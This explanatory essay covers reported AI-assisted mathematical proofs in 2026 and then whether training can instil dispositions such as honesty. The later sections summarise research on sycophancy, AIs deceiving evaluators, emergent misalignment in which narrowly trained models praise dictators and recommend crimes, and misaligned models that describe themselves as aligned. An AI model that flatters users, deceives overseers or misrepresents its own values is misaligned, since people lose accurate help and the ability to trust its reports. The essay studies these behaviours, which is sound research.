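In 2026, language models proved several theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. As far as anyone knows, nobody had found these proofs before, so the training data could not have contained them. But the developers had supplied a great deal of computing, much of the published mathematics that the proofs build on and, in some cases, expert guidance.

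### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one, each interior point is one unit from four others, which gives about 2n pairs. With a spacing of one fifth, each interior point is one unit from 12 others, four along the grid lines and eight at a slant, because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6n pairs. With well-chosen spacings, the number of pairs in larger grids grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

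OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with a "polynomial improvement", and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. Tech Jacks Solutions, which had not independently confirmed the details, gives δ as 0.014 and reports that the method uses class field towers, a construction from algebraic number theory. At that value, n^δ is only about 1.2 for a million points and 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, so the result matters for theory rather than for sets small enough to draw.

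MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* notes that the model was general-purpose. OpenAI published the result with comments from several mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, who had called its earlier claims about GPT-5 "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that models can now connect ideas across fields in ways that researchers may not have explored. Using number theory in a geometric problem fits that description, although Erdős's grids already depended on simpler number theory.

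### Covering every edge twice

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle double cover is a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. The outlines of a triangular pyramid's four faces form one, because each edge borders two faces. Graphs that cannot be drawn on paper without crossings have no such faces to use. In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that every graph has a cycle double cover unless it contains a bridge, an edge that is the only link between two parts of the graph. No loop can use a bridge, because there is no other way back across.

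In July, OpenAI announced a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the proof took just under an hour, with 64 subagents (copies of the model) working in parallel. Mathematicians had not yet fully verified it, but Bloom called it "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s.

Bloom thinks the proof combines known tools with one small, counterintuitive change. A person might have tried the natural way of labelling the graph, found that the algebra failed, and given up, but the model kept trying variations. He traces the central ideas to at least a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and criticises OpenAI's paper for not mentioning it. He suspects that this earlier work strongly influenced the proof, since models usually begin by looking up papers related to a problem. But OpenAI's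 prompt told the model not to search the web to find out whether the conjecture was solved, so the influence may have come through its training data.

The prompt also told the model to assume that a proof existed and to reject partial results. Most subagents were not told which approach currently looked best, so that they would explore different ones, while others checked each candidate proof for specified errors. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. The people who wrote the prompt therefore contributed some of the persistence that Bloom credits to the model and preserved the variety that reinforcement learning tends to reduce.

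### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach a singularity, a point where the equations no longer give a smooth solution. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that does. The Next Web reports that the work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. The flow in OpenAI's example breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on it, according to TVP World, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

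OpenAI has since published the proof and its Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published claim is narrower than the announcement and that OpenAI will not claim the prize. On 9 September, TVP World reported no independent verdict yet. By late November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treated the problem as solved and reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

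Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own papers on related fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

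Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but a laboratory can learn from it where a large search is likely to succeed. OpenAI said it had not accessed the two mathematicians' user data for the proof. It could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different, which is evidence against direct copying.

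### The October release

In early October, OpenAI published 706 significant results at once, by Understanding AI's count. The most prominent are about L-functions, whose zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are distributed. The generalised Riemann hypothesis holds that, apart from some trivial exceptions, all these zeros have a real part of exactly one half. OpenAI's model proved a weaker "quasi" version, in which the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

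The release also included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be real zeros extremely close to one, and the weaker hypothesis already excludes them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify the second proof. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI models to shorten the argument to three pages with more elementary, classical methods.

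The short version suggests that the necessary tools had existed for a long time. The proof may still have been hard to find, because shortening an argument is much easier than discovering it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said he and others had spent decades trying to prove the same result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The original Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns one such function, the zeta function. Anthropic's first reported result on the hypothesis came in August. Staff asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and, after one run failed, told it to "believe in yourself". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and wrote 31 million tokens. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related bound. Anthropic described the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas.

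Working with Claude, Alpöge developed a proof of the full hypothesis. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for one large family, the Dirichlet L-functions. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read in full.

A small program called a kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in the Mathlib library, which experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, several independently written kernels accepted the proof, and the communities certified it the next day. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

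Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed the same kinds of checks. Little reason remains to doubt that the proof is correct, but mathematicians are still working out how it works. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft from 22 November, reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

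The proof is based on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used calculus to count how many times a function vanishes at the same point, but whole numbers have no direct counterpart to that calculus. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter in which Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge cites this as one of tens of contributions by Claude that left him in awe, and he expects it to astonish other mathematicians.

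Mowshowitz also notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a "Stepanov determinant", to 16 November. The successful attempt therefore had at least two advantages over the one in August: a specialist's guidance and a recent idea from another company's AI system. The model may also have improved by then, so the two attempts do not show which change mattered most.

### Counting the failures

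A list of solved problems does not show how often a system succeeds. If a laboratory tried 1,000 open problems and solved ten, it could announce ten breakthroughs even though its success rate was 1%. Bloom points out that AI companies are trying many problems at once and reporting only their successes. The problems they solve may also be easier than their reputations suggest. Sutherland told Howlett that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, so it can stay unsolved for lack of effort.

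OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that in February the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, the fixed set of unpublished research problems described earlier. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that experts rejected one OpenAI had been confident about. Even if exactly five were correct, ten problems are so few that the success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Researchers also sometimes prompted the model during the evaluation. The contributors had already solved the problems, so each was known to have a proof that humans could find, which is not true of open problems in general.

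The charge of selective reporting applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people had long named it as the result to watch for, so nobody can say that it became important only after a model solved it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that AI systems solve only famous problems that turn out to be easy. It does not show whether the decisive contribution came from training, search or Alpöge.

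### Recombination or new ideas

One reading of these results is that models are unusually persistent at combining published ideas. The cycle double cover proof supports this reading best, because Bloom could identify both the older strategy and the small change that made it work. The other reading is that some proofs contain ideas that were not in the literature. The Riemann proof is the strongest candidate, but that judgement depends largely on the account of Alpöge, who has acknowledged that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

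The two readings overlap. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis probably required either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Most people would call such a connection a new idea, but it is also a combination of existing parts. At a low enough level, every Lean proof is a combination of known rules, so calling a proof a "recombination" is not very informative without specifying the parts.

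If the parts are published methods, the results can be placed roughly on the scale of five grades used for the digit puzzle:

| Result | Nearest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Never combined | Algebraic number theory gave a new geometric construction |
| Cycle double cover | Never combined | A known strategy worked after a small change |
| Landau–Siegel zeros | Never combined | Classical methods are enough for the short versions |
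| Navier–Stokes | Unclear | The published reports do not trace its ideas |
| Riemann hypothesis | Never combined, perhaps a part missing | Stepanov's argument needed a substitute for calculus |

These grades compare each proof with the literature. They do not show what the base models could do, because the laboratories have not published how often those models solve the same problems. If a base model would find the cycle double cover proof once in 10,000 runs, the proof was rare for that model, however new it was to mathematicians. None of the results belongs in the last grade, "not representable", since a system of models produced them. But the original Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is far longer than a model can write in a single output, so a test of single outputs would wrongly give it that grade.

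### Separating the causes

Four things could explain a system's success. Pretraining may have supplied the methods, and reinforcement learning may have made the model better at using them. A search with many agents at run time may have found an argument that a single attempt would miss. People may have chosen a promising problem, written a good prompt or suggested the right approach. Every major result above involved several of these.

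A laboratory could separate some of them by running its base model and its trained model on the same problems, both alone and in groups. All four runs would need the same number of tokens, and the laboratory would have to fix the list of problems in advance and count every failure. The base model would also need a little training in following instructions, because otherwise it might fail without attempting a proof. An invented result for 100 open problems shows how to read the comparison:

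| | One agent | 64 agents that check each other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 solved | 4 solved |
| After reinforcement learning | 6 solved | 25 solved |

Here, reinforcement learning adds six solutions for a single agent and 21 for a group, so most of its benefit appears only when combined with search. If the base model had solved 24 problems with 64 agents, pretraining and search would account for most of the result. To measure the human contribution, the laboratory could repeat the runs with and without an expert's suggestions. To test the role of a particular source, such as the 1983 paper on cycle covers, it would have to pretrain another model without that paper or any later work that explains it, which is probably affordable only for small models.

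The cycle double cover proof would be a good place to start, because OpenAI has published the prompt and the original run was short. OpenAI could give the same prompt to the base version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pretraining data presumably predate the proof. Twenty failures would be weak evidence, since the base model's success rate could still be as high as 14%, but 300 failures would lower that limit to about 1%. If each run used 64 agents for an hour, 300 runs would take 19,200 agent-hours, or about 2% of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

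If the base model failed every time, the experimenters could give it the unusual labelling and ask it to finish the proof, much as Zhou and Li supplied the first step of a Countdown solution. If the model then succeeded, the labelling would be the only step it had lacked. Reinforcement learning or search would have had to find that step, but not teach the model the rest of the argument.

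## Training a disposition that a model does not already show

A program cannot check a model's honesty or care for its users as fully as it can check a proof. Honesty and care are dispositions, stable tendencies that should hold even in situations that developers never test. A single answer reveals little about them, since an honest compliment and flattery can use the same words. Much of the debate about whether training can instil a disposition relies on comparisons with evolution and breeding.

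### Natural selection or breeding

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from natural selection that training does not produce the goal it selects for. In their example, the squirrel's ancestors didn't have brains that understood winter, food and reproduction, so they couldn't store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on their genes. Some did have a slight instinct to hide nuts, and natural selection strengthened it.

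Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work similarly, by amplifying whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They suspect that this is how chatbots acquired an impulse to flatter users. Their argument is partly about missing variation. Natural selection never selected against squirrels that cared about their genes, because no such squirrels existed.

The January 2026 LessWrong post that compares developers to breeders, because both choose the conditions, offers dogs as a more hopeful example. People bred dogs to live with them, and most dogs are friendly. The post also argues that gradient descent can give a model concepts that breeding could hardly put into a genome. A language model can already explain what honesty is, but it may lack a link between that concept and its own conduct. The post accepts that having the concept does not automatically create this link. In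 terms of the digit puzzle, the model may have the parts but never have combined them.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI, an optimist says that breeding works only with traits already present in the wild animal, whereas developers can train a network from scratch. The claim about breeding is too strict, since fruit flies also responded to selection on new mutations, but it is roughly right for short breeding programmes. A pessimist answers with cases where breeders got something they hadn't wanted. When they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. When they selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae. The breeders controlled the environment and the selection in both cases, but the existing variation allowed an easier response than the one they intended.

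The strongest reply to the breeding analogy is that selection constrains only the traits somebody measures. A tiger's prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so there was little pressure against a coat that looks bright orange to people. Developers may similarly leave a trait unconstrained because none of their tests detects it. Such a trait may matter only when the model has options it never had in training, such as acting without supervision, and developers cannot realistically test all of those options. Breeders, by contrast, start with an animal whose other traits they know well.

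Optimists answer that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which constrains a model much more than a single score for reproductive success. This answer is good for behaviour that the examples cover but weaker for the tiger problem, because developers cannot write examples about a trait they have not thought of.

### How developers supply a missing trait

Reward alone cannot reinforce a disposition that a model never shows, just as it cannot reinforce a solution that the model never samples. A mathematics problem that the model always fails has no effect on training, but a missing disposition may lead training to strengthen something else. Suppose a user describes a hopeless business plan and none of the model's eight replies says so. Some replies will still be warmer than others, and if raters prefer those, training will make the model warmer without making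 it more honest.

Developers often also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the standard version, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and one reply scores a point more than all the others. If that reply starts at 1%, the best policy gives it a probability of 99.6%, but if it starts at one in a million, the best policy gives it only about 2%. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* finds this kind of penalty reassuring because it discourages outputs that the starting model would hardly ever give, but it also discourages a good trait that the starting model hardly ever shows.

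Developers therefore usually supply the trait before they reward it. They can write demonstrations for supervised training, or write principles and have a model use them to generate or judge replies. They can also use a prompt to elicit the behaviour, then train the model on the resulting replies with the prompt removed, so that the behaviour becomes the default.

Suppose a model admits that it doesn't know something in one out of 10,000 answers, but in 60% of answers when a prompt asks it to be open about its uncertainty. The developer would get about 600 training examples from 1,000 prompted answers, but would need about six million answers to get that many without the prompt. The prompt supplies the variation here, although the model must already be able to follow it.

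### What pretraining text says about AI

Developers can also supply a disposition much earlier, during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each and varied the discussion of AI systems in their pretraining text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added generated documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

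They then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as deceiving its evaluators. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the experimenters wrote none for the other 1,503. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
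|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the 45% for ordinary text is weak evidence of a bad disposition. The 9% shows a clear preference for the aligned action, and that preference also appeared on questions without related documents.

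All four models then received the same post-training, including supervised examples and training on preferences between pairs of answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. That would fit the breeding analogy, since breeders can select against a trait only if some animals show it.

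These results come from one training run per model. The evaluation used multiple-choice questions about what an assistant would do, so it did not measure what the model does over a long task. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) supplied values more directly. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments followed a written set of principles, called a constitution, and made up about 0.55% of the training text. Some models were trained on them throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all received the same post-training.

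The models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution better. They also chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, where late comments brought no improvement. Starting early improved results on these dilemmas by about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Late comments were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

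Tice and colleagues found less benefit from starting early. After post-training, their model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when documents about well-behaved AIs had been added throughout training, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many had been added, all in the last 1% of training. The benefit may have been smaller because the documents described situations like those in the test. A model may learn from such documents late in training, but need more exposure to apply general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas.

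Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers written to match the constitution. The model had learned a character with the intended values, but post-training still had to make the assistant take on that character. In both experiments, the developers supplied the disposition through text, so neither shows gradient descent producing values that were absent from its training data.

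### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in 2026 to explain how post-training generally works. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Post-training then selects one of these characters and refines it into the assistant. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives the testable prediction that the base model should already contain all the ingredients of the assistant's character.

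Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such ingredients in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They had each checkpoint continue stories about a character with a trait, such as malice, and stories about a character with the opposite trait. The average difference in the model's internal activations between the two sets of stories gave a direction for the trait, called a persona vector. They tested a vector by adding it to the activations while the model generated text, then measuring whether the trait became stronger.

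Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors also worked in the post-trained model, although the direction had changed considerably by the end of pretraining. They conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which researchers could detect equally well in the activations of base and instruction-tuned models.

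The four traits in the OLMo experiment were malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, all common in human writing. Even so, the vector for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore supports the idea of selection when the trait is familiar, but does not show what would happen with a trait that no character in the text displayed. An assistant's disposition may also be a new combination of familiar traits, such as deference to its developers together with a refusal to deceive anyone on their behalf.

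### A trait that nobody targeted

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In their original experiment, as described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they trained an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 chosen in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. One explanation is that the model treated the examples as evidence about what kind of character it was playing.

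Nadaf tested whether that character existed before the narrow training, using a 14-billion-weight model that already followed instructions. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations between the two prompts were similar across four unrelated topics and gave a small set of shared directions.

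Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout narrow training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any narrow training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Before narrow training, the model had given no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at Betley's eight questions, so its rate was probably below 0.75%. The activations suggest that training brought out a trait that was already there, which sampling answers alone would not have revealed. However, the starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment does not show where the directions in its activations came from. Removing those directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which makes the result less specific.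 When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and code presented as teaching material, the teaching material produced at least as many misaligned answers, unlike in Betley's experiment.

Other evidence points to a shared, easily reached disposition. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on different narrow datasets moves models in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that the broad change is easier for the optimiser to reach than a narrow one. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and resembles the correlated responses that breeders get when one gene affects several traits. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect the models they tested from emergent misalignment.

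The disposition may be less unified than the word "character" suggests. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model with 32 billion weights on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. Asking the second group about their values would have given the wrong answer.

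### Telling a built trait from a selected one

To show that training built a trait, an experimenter would first have to show that the starting model lacked it. Finding that the model rarely shows the trait is not enough, as Nadaf's 400 answers illustrate. The experimenter would also have to try prompts that might elicit the trait and search the activations for directions that produce it.

A cleaner test would control the pretraining text, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with letter replacements. An experimenter could train a small model on generated stories in which no character ever volunteers that they made a mistake, then reward it for accurate reports on one kind of task. A few sampled reports would have to mention a mistake by accident for the reward to reinforce. If the trained model then admitted mistakes in quite different tasks, and no direction found before training could produce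 this behaviour, that would be good evidence that training had built the disposition. If the experimenter instead used demonstrations of people admitting mistakes, the data would supply the trait, and the test would show only how far it generalised.

Good behaviour in tests cannot show whether a trait was built or selected, or even whether the model has it. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 honest answers in a row are still consistent with a dishonesty rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to situations like those in the test. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues tried three ways to counter emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training, adding harmless training afterwards, and using training prompts that explicitly asked for the bad behaviour. With each method, the models passed general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that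 resembled the original training data.

Two dispositions can also produce the same behaviour throughout training. A model that tries to help users and one that tries to win their approval will give the same answers wherever raters can recognise good help. Their answers differ when a bad answer looks better to the rater than a good one. To tell the two models apart, testers need questions where they know the right answer and the rater does not.
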